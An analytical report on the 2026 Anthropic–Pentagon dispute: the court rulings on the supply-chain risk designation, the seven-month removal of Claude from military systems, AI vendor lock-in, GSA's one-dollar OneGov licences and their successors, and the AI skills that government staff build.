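Much of the difference comes from the statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this covers hidden attacks but not a company's open insistence on a contract term. The 2018 law is broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that the majority read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority did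 not require bad motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

Henderson thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" in isolation. It appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it must also mean something subversive and deceptive. She did not believe Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a different kind of threat.

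The majority's reading could also apply to the other labs. They all train their models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI also runs classifiers that it can update itself. If shaping what a model will do counts as manipulation regardless of motive, OpenAI's safety software seems to fit the definition at least as well as anything in Claude Gov. The Pentagon has not suggested designating OpenAI, but under this reading the company's oversight would last only as long as the Pentagon accepted it, whatever the contract provides.

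The judges also disagreed about free speech, and the statutes don't explain that disagreement. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She pointed out that Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk level had risen. She also noted that nobody had recorded a concern about Anthropic as a supplier before the argument became public, and that Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

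The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a single exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin was also judging the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which were much harder to explain as caution about military software. Even so, the D.C. Circuit's account is hard to reconcile with the government's statement to Lin that it feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If that is true, signing the clause would not have removed the risk that supposedly justified the exclusion.

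The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the penalties took effect, since it could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access. The majority in Washington found that any procedural error had done no harm, because Anthropic received the supporting papers on 19 March, responded, and had not changed Hegseth's mind by 3 June.

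The exclusion under the 2018 law stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

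### Whether legal power makes contracts secondary

Some who follow these disputes think the contract terms hardly matter, because a government that can punish or commandeer a company doesn't need its agreement. This view combines several claims, and the Anthropic dispute supports some better than others.

The government can exclude a firm quickly. Within hours of Trump's order on 27 February, GSA announced it was removing Claude from its AI platform for agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked it. Treasury and Veterans Affairs followed within days. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had every reason to estimate high, but even a tenth of that total loss would exceed what the Pentagon could have paid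 it under the 2025 award. The Pentagon therefore has much more leverage over a lab through the lab's other customers than through its own spending.

But that leverage has legal limits. Government lawyers conceded to Lin that no statute authorised the most damaging measure, the ban on contractors having any dealings with Anthropic. The exclusion that survives keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including when contractors supply it, but doesn't stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated commercial work.

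Henderson thought fear of exclusion would make firms accept the government's terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and being treated as a security threat. The eight companies that joined the classified networks in May all accepted lawful operational use, which fits her prediction. But Hegseth had said in February, before he designated anyone, that his other vendors didn't share Anthropic's concerns, so some may have been willing anyway. And the only company known to have been threatened beforehand refused the Pentagon's terms.

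It is less clear whether the government can compel a firm to supply a model it already has. Trump and Hegseth told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. Anthropic had already offered to help with the transition, so their power to enforce this was never tested. An installed model is also an easy case because it keeps working without any action by its maker. Rozenshtein found that the government's legal argument under the Defense Production Act weakens when it also wants the firm's restrictions removed.

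The argument is weakest at the last step, making an unwilling firm keep improving its model. New legislation might remove the legal doubt about forced retraining without solving the practical problem. Inspectors can count and drive the tanks a reluctant factory delivers, but a lab's next model depends on the judgement of researchers who can resign, or stay and do merely adequate work. To detect merely adequate work, the official who receives the model would have to know how good it could have been.

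Compulsion would also give the Pentagon more reason to distrust Anthropic's work. The Pentagon had already told the courts that it could not trust a resentful Anthropic to train the next version of Claude honestly. Lin made the related point that Hegseth had threatened, in the same meeting, to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it.

A government can tolerate that weakness while it has other willing suppliers, and the Pentagon has moved most of its classified work to them. This suggests that competition gives it more control than the power to compel does. If every leading lab insisted on the same limit, excluding them all would leave the Pentagon without their frontier models.

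The government obtained Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, by asking for it. In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials on the model before releasing it outside the company. It later gave government partners access and helped secure critical software at no charge to national security customers. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the administration was still working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats on the day in May when its lawyers argued that the military could not rely on Anthropic. By then the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was among the agencies deploying the model, according to news reports that Lin cites.

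## Whether the government can replace or do without a supplier

While the NSA was starting to use Mythos, other parts of the Pentagon were removing Claude from their systems, which took about seven months. The removal is the best evidence so far of how hard it is for a government to change suppliers after building its work around a model.

An agency that relies on one firm has no working model if it loses that firm. With a handful of suppliers, it can lose any one and carry on, but it would still be in trouble if they all refused the same request or raised prices together. In February 2026 the Pentagon relied on one firm. Michael told reporters in September that it had been "solely reliant on one model", Vincent reports. He presumably meant for classified work, because GenAI.mil had offered Gemini for unclassified work since December. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude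 After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* noted at the time of the ban that Gemini and ChatGPT were available on unclassified systems and that Claude had no like-for-like substitute. The Pentagon could buy rival models but had not yet installed them on the systems it used for its most sensitive work.

### What ties a customer to a model

Vendor lock-in is a customer's inability to leave a supplier without large cost or delay. With language models, it comes from what the customer builds around the model, since anyone can type the same question into a different chatbot.

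Much of the work of replacing a model is changing the software connected to it. Code that connects a model to a database sends requests in a certain format and needs answers that the rest of the program can read. A different model may write dates another way or search the database at the wrong moment, and someone has to find and fix each fault. According to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months*, Claude was often part of the Pentagon's existing systems, which made it hard to remove without disrupting other work. Users there expected rebuilding connections and retesting the systems to take more effort than buying a substitute.

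Prompts and tests also become tailored to one model. Staff reword an instruction until it works, and the final wording may contain warnings against mistakes that only that model makes. Similarly, if Claude tended to confuse two similar place names, a careful office would have written test questions about place names but might have none about the next model's mistakes.

Users also adapt to a particular model, which makes replacing it riskier. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she told Scientific American that she expected a slightly higher risk of this bias early in the switch, because users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement made different ones. The most skilled users would be most at risk because they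 had built the most customised ways of working.

Some users did not want to give up Claude. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026) reported in March that Pentagon staff and contractors considered it better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch, and others planned to return to Claude once the dispute was settled. They had some reason to hope, since *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that was still not entirely aligned on Anthropic on 3 September. Offices that expect a ban to be lifted have little reason to spend months rebuilding their tools.

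Security approval adds delay even if everyone is willing to switch suppliers. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying replacements for classified and military networks could take 12 to 18 months, according to Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns*.

A customer may also depend on a model without knowing it. Some products that contractors had sold to the government contained Claude or were made with its help. On 2 March the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Four months later, on 9 July, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems by 1 August and remove the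 products by 1 September (Breaking Defense, 2026).

The appeals court accepted the difficulty of examining each contractor's uses of Claude as a reason for a blanket exclusion. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the majority said Hegseth had preferred a clean break to the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of such a review. His choice may have been sensible, but it suggests the Pentagon had no ready list of where Claude was being used. An agency that kept such a list, along with its own prompts and test questions, could plan a change of supplier before it needed one.

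Palantir sits between the users and the model, which probably made the change easier. Engineers could replace the model once, inside Maven, while analysts kept the same screens and databases. This arrangement also makes Palantir harder to replace than any of the labs whose models it uses.

### How the removal went

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the removal order. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it 6 March, so the 180 days it allowed ended on 2 September. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day after Trump ordered the phase-out. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said the military was using Anthropic's products in its Iran operations and would need more than a month just to start moving off them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace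 Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

In June, Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of the transition. BFM.ru (2026), a Russian business news site, reported on 26 August that the Pentagon had removed 90% of Anthropic's products. Michael gave the same figure on 10 September and promised to finish by the end of the month. On 5 October, a Pentagon official said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of BBC reporting.

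By its own account, the Pentagon finished removing the software. It was about a month late if the deadline is counted from Davies's order. But MeriTalk reports that military offices and contractors had until 29 September to remove it, and the Air Force laboratory's letter also implies a deadline near the end of that month. Measured against the 29 September deadline, the Pentagon was at most six days late.

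The percentages are harder to interpret. Michael's June figure referred to infrastructure, the August report counted products, and he gave his September figure when asked about classified systems. A product that one office uses twice a week and a system that supports a whole command might each count as one item. Ninety per cent of the products could account for much less than 90% of the use, particularly if the offices that relied on Claude most were the last to give it up.

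Most of these figures also come from Michael, a party to the dispute, who had reason to present the removal as quick and easy. He said on 10 September that all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". But former defence officials and contractors, mostly speaking anonymously, told the BBC that the military used Claude until late September, and Genbeta reports that it was still in Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Both accounts could be partly true if Maven offered a new model by default while some users kept Claude, but nobody has confirmed this.

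There is good evidence that the military kept using Claude. Stanley acknowledged its use in Iran operations in March, and by Michael's own figures, a tenth of the work still had not been moved in September. According to the BBC's sources, the military used Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering as well as for operations against Iran, and valued it for processing large amounts of information. Most of this use was within the rules, since Trump's order had allowed a phase-out. It shows that the Pentagon judged keeping Claude through six months of war to be less risky than going without it.

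Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". But an agency can stop using a chatbot quickly if it is prepared to do without one. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude, so they stopped using the model without replacing it. The Pentagon couldn't pause its intelligence work, so its seven months are a better guide to how long replacement takes.

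Even after removing Claude completely, the Pentagon can still use any Claude-written code it owns, because that code runs without Claude. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court that the designation it was reviewing would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a military system. The lawyers added that the Pentagon could still forbid this by other means.

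### What the change cost

The Pentagon has not published the cost of removing Claude, and it declined to discuss the details of the transition with Scientific American. Saunders predicted a "substantial cost", which is plausible, but gave no figure. Most of the expense was probably staff time spent finding where Claude was used, rebuilding tools and repeating security tests, which would not appear on a lab's invoices.

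Contractors paid for some of the switch away from Claude. Within days of the ban, ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Contractors had reason to hurry, because the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* warned that they might have to certify that they did not use Claude on Pentagon work. The Pentagon may eventually pay for these changes through higher contract prices.

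The Pentagon took about seven months, less time than forecast. Saunders had expected certification alone to take 12 to 18 months. Capacity attributes a figure of up to 18 months to Pentagon users, but both articles seem to draw on the same Reuters reporting, so they shouldn't count as two independent estimates. The forecasters may have assumed the normal pace of approval, whereas the Pentagon was working to a deadline the president had set.

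There is little evidence on performance. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either, but no independent comparison supports or contradicts him. The Pentagon probably didn't install new versions of Claude while it was removing it, so users may have been comparing a recent ChatGPT with a Claude several months old. That would still be a good reason to prefer ChatGPT, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI made the better model.

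Another official's experience suggests that the choice of model may matter less than how well it connects to other systems. The official pays for Claude at home and told Vincent that it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, where it was impossible to build agents or have the model read email, and replacing one good model with another would not fix those problems.

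The removal also gives a rough idea of how a sudden withdrawal would have affected the Pentagon. Before the ban, sources quoted in *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* thought the military would need three months or longer to regain such a powerful tool on its classified networks. Stanley expected to need more than a month to begin. If Claude had stopped working on 27 February, the Pentagon might have had no frontier model on those networks for the first one to three months of its war with Iran, unless the emergency had sped up approvals. Claude kept running, so the Pentagon never faced that gap.

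### Who the new suppliers are

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its Secret and Top Secret networks. Michael told CNBC, according to DefenseScoop, that the department had deliberately chosen a mix of proprietary model companies, open-source developers and infrastructure companies. Because these companies supply different things, they are not fully interchangeable.

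| Company | What it mainly brings | Does it train frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The GPT models behind ChatGPT | Yes |
| Google | Gemini, plus its own cloud and chips | Yes |
| SpaceX | Grok, through xAI, which it acquired in 2026 | Yes |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | That is its aim |
| Nvidia | Chips, and some open-weight models | It trains models, but not the leading ones |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | It trains models, but not the leading ones |
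| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services | It trains models, but not the leading ones |
| Oracle | Cloud services | No |

Only three of the eight companies are frontier labs, and all three already held awards from 2025. The Pentagon therefore gained no new frontier lab in May, and it had just excluded one of its four. But the number of frontier labs it could use on classified networks rose from one to as many as three. That increase may have taken some time, since DefenseScoop could not establish which of the companies were already authorised to operate on those networks.

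Using several labs protects the Pentagon well against problems that affect one lab at a time. Suppose each of three labs has a one in ten chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, through bankruptcy, a dispute or a security breach. If those chances are independent, the Pentagon could expect to lose all three in the same year about once in a thousand years. But a single event, such as a court ruling or a flaw in a chip they all used, could stop all three at once. If the chance of such an event were one in fifty each year, the Pentagon could expect to lose all three about once in fifty years, and adding a fourth lab with the same weakness would not help.

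A signed agreement is also less useful than a replacement that is ready to run. To switch within days, the Pentagon would need to have approved the second model, connected it to the same databases and tested it regularly on the same work. That costs money every month, even when nothing goes wrong, and a department under pressure to save could easily let it lapse.

The government can also turn to smaller firms. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that defence AI start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and combatant commanders after the ban. A start-up that trains its own model for a narrow task, such as reading radar images, can make the Pentagon less dependent on the big labs for that task, but if it builds its product on a big lab's model, the Pentagon still depends on that lab and now on the start-up as well.

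### The argument that the state depends on the labs

The case for calling the government dependent can be set out in four steps:

1. The government cannot make a model as good as the best ones.
2. Only a few firms can.
3. Each of those firms can withhold its next model.
4. So the government depends on those firms.

The claim that the government can't currently build an equivalent model is hard to dispute, for the reasons of computing power and know-how given earlier. A critic could reply that an open-weight model would be enough for most office tasks, and Michael counts open-source models among the department's "multiple different paths". This reply is weaker for cyber operations. Officials wanted access to Mythos while their colleagues were expelling the firm that made it, so they evidently didn't think the models they already had were good enough.

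It matters less that only a few firms can make such models if those firms compete, and there is strong evidence that they do. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI were negotiating their own terms with the Pentagon while it was threatening Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he should not have rushed the deal that replaced Anthropic's and that OpenAI's deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

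But the labs also resemble one another. They hire from the same small group of researchers, and OpenAI said it had sought protections on the same two subjects as Anthropic. The Pentagon's position is stronger than this resemblance suggests, because it needs only one lab to accept its terms, but it has only three labs left on its list.

The best objection to the claim that a firm can withhold its next model is that doing so would be foolish. A lab needs the government's goodwill to keep its other customers, as defence contractors showed when they dropped Claude. Anthropic gave agencies access to Mythos while it was suing the government, so a friendlier firm seems unlikely to refuse.

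Goodwill offers only limited protection, however, because it gives a lab a reason to sell the government something, but not necessarily its best model, as soon as that model is ready and at the same price as before. A lab short of computing power might serve its largest commercial customers first, and officials might not learn that a stronger model existed. We can learn little about this from the experience of 2026, because the Pentagon ended the relationship and Anthropic wanted to continue it. No lab has yet held back a model the government wanted, so the government's reaction is untested.

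The government depends on the labs for the newest models, but it could keep a good model running without them. This kind of dependence is not unusual, since the Air Force can't build its own jet engines either. But models become outdated much faster than engines, so the government has to return to the labs more often, and it can choose a different lab each time.

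## One-dollar licences for civilian agencies

From the autumn of 2025, civilian agencies could try another lab for almost nothing, which made it easier to choose a different one. GSA had negotiated offers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through OneGov, its programme of technology deals for the whole federal government, and an agency that took all four would have paid a total of $2.89.

### What the four offers included

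| Offer | Price per agency | Length | Announced terms on security and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1.00 | One year | None |
| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1.00 | Up to one year | FedRAMP High for the government version |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 | One year | FedRAMP High, plus unspecified "data privacy" features |
| Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 | A path to subscriptions that meet federal security standards |

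OpenAI added introductory training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models, according to GSA. Anthropic's offer covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch, and included technical help and what GSA called "continuous updates". GSA announced that xAI had assigned engineers to help agencies fit Grok into their work.

Google's package offered the most beyond a chatbot. GSA (2025) listed search across an agency's own files, image and video generation, and tools for staff to build agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, wrote in *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (2025) that agencies could also connect the package to their databases and tune models on Google's cloud.

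At $1 per agency, a department with 80,000 staff would have paid the same as a commission with 50. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) instead gives Claude's price as $1 per user. Even at that price, an agency of 10,000 people would have paid only $10,000.

GSA's four announcements said little about government data, and none addressed whether a supplier may train its next model on what officials type. The suppliers' own terms may have done so. Approval under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, doesn't settle the question. It means that a service protects data well against intruders, and High is the strictest level. xAI presented the more secure Grok subscriptions as an upgrade, which implies that the 42-cent version did not meet the same standards.

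### Why a lab would charge a dollar

A lab that sells a year of service for a dollar loses only the cost of running the model, because it has already paid to train it. Suppose that cost is $5 a month per employee, an invented figure, and an agency has 10,000 employees with accounts. The promotional year then costs the lab about $600,000. If the agency goes on to pay $15 a month per employee, the lab takes in $1.8 million a year, spends $600,000 of it on computing, and recovers its loss in six months. If only half of such agencies stay, it recovers the loss in a year. The $15 is the monthly licence fee that OpenAI waived in its next government deal, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.

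During the year of one-dollar licences, an agency's staff and software adapt to one model, which makes it harder for the agency to change suppliers. The same kinds of adaptation slowed the Pentagon's switch from Claude. Free technical help from the supplier speeds up this process. An agency would be foolish to refuse that help, but it would have to redo much of the work if it switched to another supplier.

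Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, thinks habit ties agencies to these products more than technology does. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she says most people stay with a tool because it is "such a pain to migrate". Staff may also keep using AI after their agency cancels a licence. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

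At renewal, an agency compares the supplier's price with a rival's price plus the cost of switching. If a rival would charge $1.5 million a year and switching would take $500,000 of staff time, staying is cheaper in the first year at any price below $2 million. The rival can cut its price to offset the switching cost, so the agency still has some bargaining power, but less than before its staff settled on one product.

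The supplier also knows how much the agency uses the model. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, welcomed this in December 2025. He expected suppliers to show agencies their usage and its cost, and to base prices on them, which would be more open than most software pricing. But a supplier can also tell from usage records which agencies would find it hardest to leave.

Tillipman therefore urged agencies to use the promotional period to secure good terms and "build the capacity to walk away". She noted that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, warns against below-cost introductory prices because they can weaken the buyer later.

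### The case for cheap trials

GSA has a good answer to some of this. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase, according to GSA. In an ordinary purchase, officials have to specify what they want before they have used the product. With a one-dollar licence, they could spend a dollar and some staff time to test on their own documents whether a model summarised public comments accurately or invented some of them.

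The offers also let agencies compare suppliers. GSA ran a separate platform, USAi, where agencies could test several labs' models side by side. In February 2026 GSA described the platform as free, but it has since begun charging. Stanton also argued that a single negotiator for the whole government gets better terms than dozens of agencies buying separately through resellers.

It is unknown how many agencies seriously compared AI tools. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools through OneGov, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. Those totals do not distinguish an agency that ordered one chatbot and gave it to everyone from one that tested four on the same tasks. The licences cost almost nothing, but agencies still had to find people to write the tests and record the results.

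### What happened when the offers ran out

The Claude offer nearly ended seven months early. GSA dropped Anthropic after Trump's order of 27 February 2026. *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) reports that Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, said the deal was over. After Judge Lin suspended the order, GSA restored Anthropic's earlier position (GSA, 2026).

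Some effects of the order outlasted it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had begun moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. But Claude's civilian use grew overall. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that weekly users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October. It gives no absolute numbers, so the growth may have started from a small base.

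In August, GSA still had no public plan for replacing the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers, which were all due to end on 30 September. On 10 September it announced a new agreement with OpenAI, which runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026 and gives agencies 50% off charges for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Agencies pay no platform fee and have no minimum purchase. The agreement also includes GSA's own terms on protecting government data, which the 2025 announcement had not mentioned. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same basis.

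Anthropic extended its $1 offer to 31 October, and on 27 October it announced a new agreement that gives agencies 40% off and likewise sets no minimum. Google has kept its introductory price for longer. It extended the Gemini offer to 15 November and then to 28 February 2027 (Will 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Grok was priced at 42 cents until March, so two of the four labs were still charging less than a dollar in December 2026.

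These results only partly support the warnings about lost leverage. Agencies now pay far more than a dollar for ChatGPT and Claude, but they got large discounts without promising any spending. Gemini also gives them a cheap alternative for a few more months, although Google may hope to win over agencies whose other suppliers have started charging.

It is harder to judge whether half price is a good deal, because the labs set the list prices and big private customers also negotiate discounts. GSA calls OpenAI's pricing "stable", but a fixed percentage discount gives agencies little protection if the lab can raise its list price. GSA's announcement does not mention a cap.

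Charging by use has mixed effects on dependence. An agency with no minimum to meet can try a rival on one task without paying for idle accounts, but its budget is less predictable. Buyers struggle to forecast such costs because suppliers do not explain clearly how they count and bill for tokens, the research firm Gartner said, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. The supplier also earns more whenever staff use the model more. Anthropic is launching a programme to help agencies "make the most of their Claude use", which should be useful to them and will also increase its sales.

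The clearest sign of dependence came from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, with the $1 offer about to end, HHS announced plans to buy more Claude services without competitive bidding. It argued in the notice that only Claude could meet its needs (FedScoop, *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*, 2026). Those needs included chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis, which every leading chatbot offers.

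Tillipman read the notice as an admission that HHS depended on Claude. If switching had become too painful or expensive, she said, the department had negotiated badly despite all the warnings. She also doubted that avoiding trouble justified skipping competition.

HHS can defend the award as a stopgap, since it plans to hold a competition and sign agreements with several suppliers. Agencies also have to justify buying without competition, which gives their officials a reason to describe a product as irreplaceable. Yet the FDA was already moving Elsa to Gemini, so the department knew it could change models when it had to. Engineers can replace the model inside Elsa once for everybody, as they could inside Maven, but thousands of employees with their own saved projects each have to move separately, which supports Tillipman's point about habit.

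### What the savings figure implies

GSA credits the OneGov AI deals with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The saving is about $400 per employee. GSA does not explain the calculation in its announcement, but since agencies paid almost nothing, the figure is probably the list price of the same licences. If so, those licences at half price would cost about $700 million, close to the $800 million combined ceiling of the Pentagon's four awards.

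That estimate assumes that use stays the same, list prices do not change, and every agency gets OpenAI's discount. At Anthropic's 40% discount, the bill would be $840 million. The estimate also assumes that billing by use would cost the same as billing by licence, which is doubtful. Many of the 3.5 million may rarely open a chatbot and would cost little or nothing under the new pricing, but an employee who sets an agent to work for hours could run up charges far above $400.

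The $1.4 billion figure also overstates the savings, because agencies would not have bought list-price licences for millions of people. If they would have bought them for one employee in four, they saved about $350 million. The rest is the list value of access that agencies accepted at a dollar but might not have bought at full price. Some of that access was surely useful, but it doesn't count as savings.

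Anthropic estimates that the discounts it is offering after the promotions will save the government $1 billion. If that is 40% of the list price, the expected use would cost $2.5 billion at list price, and governments would pay Anthropic $1.5 billion. Anthropic does not give the period, and the offer extends to state and local governments, so the federal share could be much smaller. Still, $1.5 billion is more than seven times the ceiling of the Pentagon award Anthropic won in 2025, so civilian offices could become the larger customer.

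### What an agency keeps when a licence lapses

None of the four offers gave agencies a copy of a model, so an agency whose licence lapses loses access to the model and to any AI agents its staff built on Google's platform. It would presumably also lose access to any model it had tuned on Google's cloud.

Anthropic says a federal security team used its Mythos model to find and fix, in about two days, a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a critical system. Human testers had missed the flaw a month earlier. The company doesn't name the agency, but if the account is right, the repair will last even if the agency never pays Anthropic again. To find the next flaw as quickly, the team would need Mythos or something comparable.

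Trained users and written procedures also outlast the licence. A benefits office might have a checklist for using a model to summarise case files that says when a person must check the result. Most of that checklist would work with another supplier's model or an open-weight one. Staff who have learned not to trust one model's citations will be right to be as careful with the next. The agency gains competence only in using models, and that competence fades as people change jobs unless someone keeps the procedures up to date.

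An agency that used its year of one-dollar licences to compare models would have a record of how each performed on its own work. With that record, it could test a new model within days and credibly tell a supplier that it was ready to leave. HHS will soon need such a record to judge the bids in its own competition.

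## What government staff and institutions learn to do themselves

Judging rival bids takes more skill than drafting letters with a chatbot, but far less than building an AI model. The table divides competence into four levels. Government staff have reached some of these levels to a much greater degree than others.

| Level | What staff can do | What they need besides an account |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Get good work out of a finished model and catch its mistakes | Practice, and knowledge of the subject |
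| Building | Connect a model to databases and other software, or set up agents | Programming access, and permission to use the data |
| Evaluation and adaptation | Measure what a model can do, and fine-tune it where it falls short | Their own test data and, for fine-tuning, either the weights or the supplier's tuning service |
| Training | Make a new model from raw data | Tens of thousands of chips, and researchers who have done it before |

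Practice at one level doesn't automatically lead to the next. For example, a clerk can use spreadsheets for twenty years without learning to write spreadsheet software.

In 1990 the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends on related knowledge the firm already has. A firm that does its own research therefore makes discoveries and also gets better at understanding other people's. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy this ability by hiring consultants, because much of it consists of knowing the firm's own problems. They also warned that a firm that neglects a fast-moving field may stop noticing the advances it is missing.

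The theory is about firms, but it should apply to agencies too, because it concerns how people learn. Suppose a lab briefs two offices on its next model. In one office, an engineer who has spent a year fine-tuning open-weight models asks how the new model handles long documents and works out which of her tests she needs to rewrite. The other office has nobody with her experience and learns little beyond the release date. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, offices that already have the most expertise will learn the most from the briefings and seminars in the Pentagon's 2025 awards.

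### What the GenAI.mil figures measure

The best evidence on use comes from GenAI.mil. At the start of July, less than seven months after it opened, the platform had almost 1.7 million users, roughly half of the Pentagon's service members, civilians and contractors (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In late September, a top official said that more than 2 million people had used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

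The officials' numbers are hard to reconcile. In the same week as Graham's report, James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform, which cannot be right if 2 million used it in one week. He may have been repeating the July count. Mazol added that about 500,000 people seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). But in June, Michael, the technology chief, had said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, 2026). Michael probably meant everyone who had ever logged in. Mazol's 500,000 is the more useful number because it separates people who have made the tool part of their work from people who have only tried it.

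Average use was light in the first months. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by May, or about 44 prompts per person in just over five months. Many people joined partway through, so their weekly rate was higher than this average suggests. But the heaviest users probably wrote most of the prompts, so the typical user may have written only a few dozen or fewer.

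These figures don't measure competence, since they don't show whether the answers were right, whether staff caught errors, or whether the finished work improved. On those questions, officials have mostly offered anecdotes. Michael said AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Both men were promoting the platform, and neither mentioned what readers in Congress thought of the reports.

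Even if the time saving is real, staff may learn less about the programmes they report on. A person who spends weeks writing a report on a programme learns a good deal about it. To learn as much from a draft they get in an afternoon, they have to check it closely against the papers, which uses up some of the time saved.

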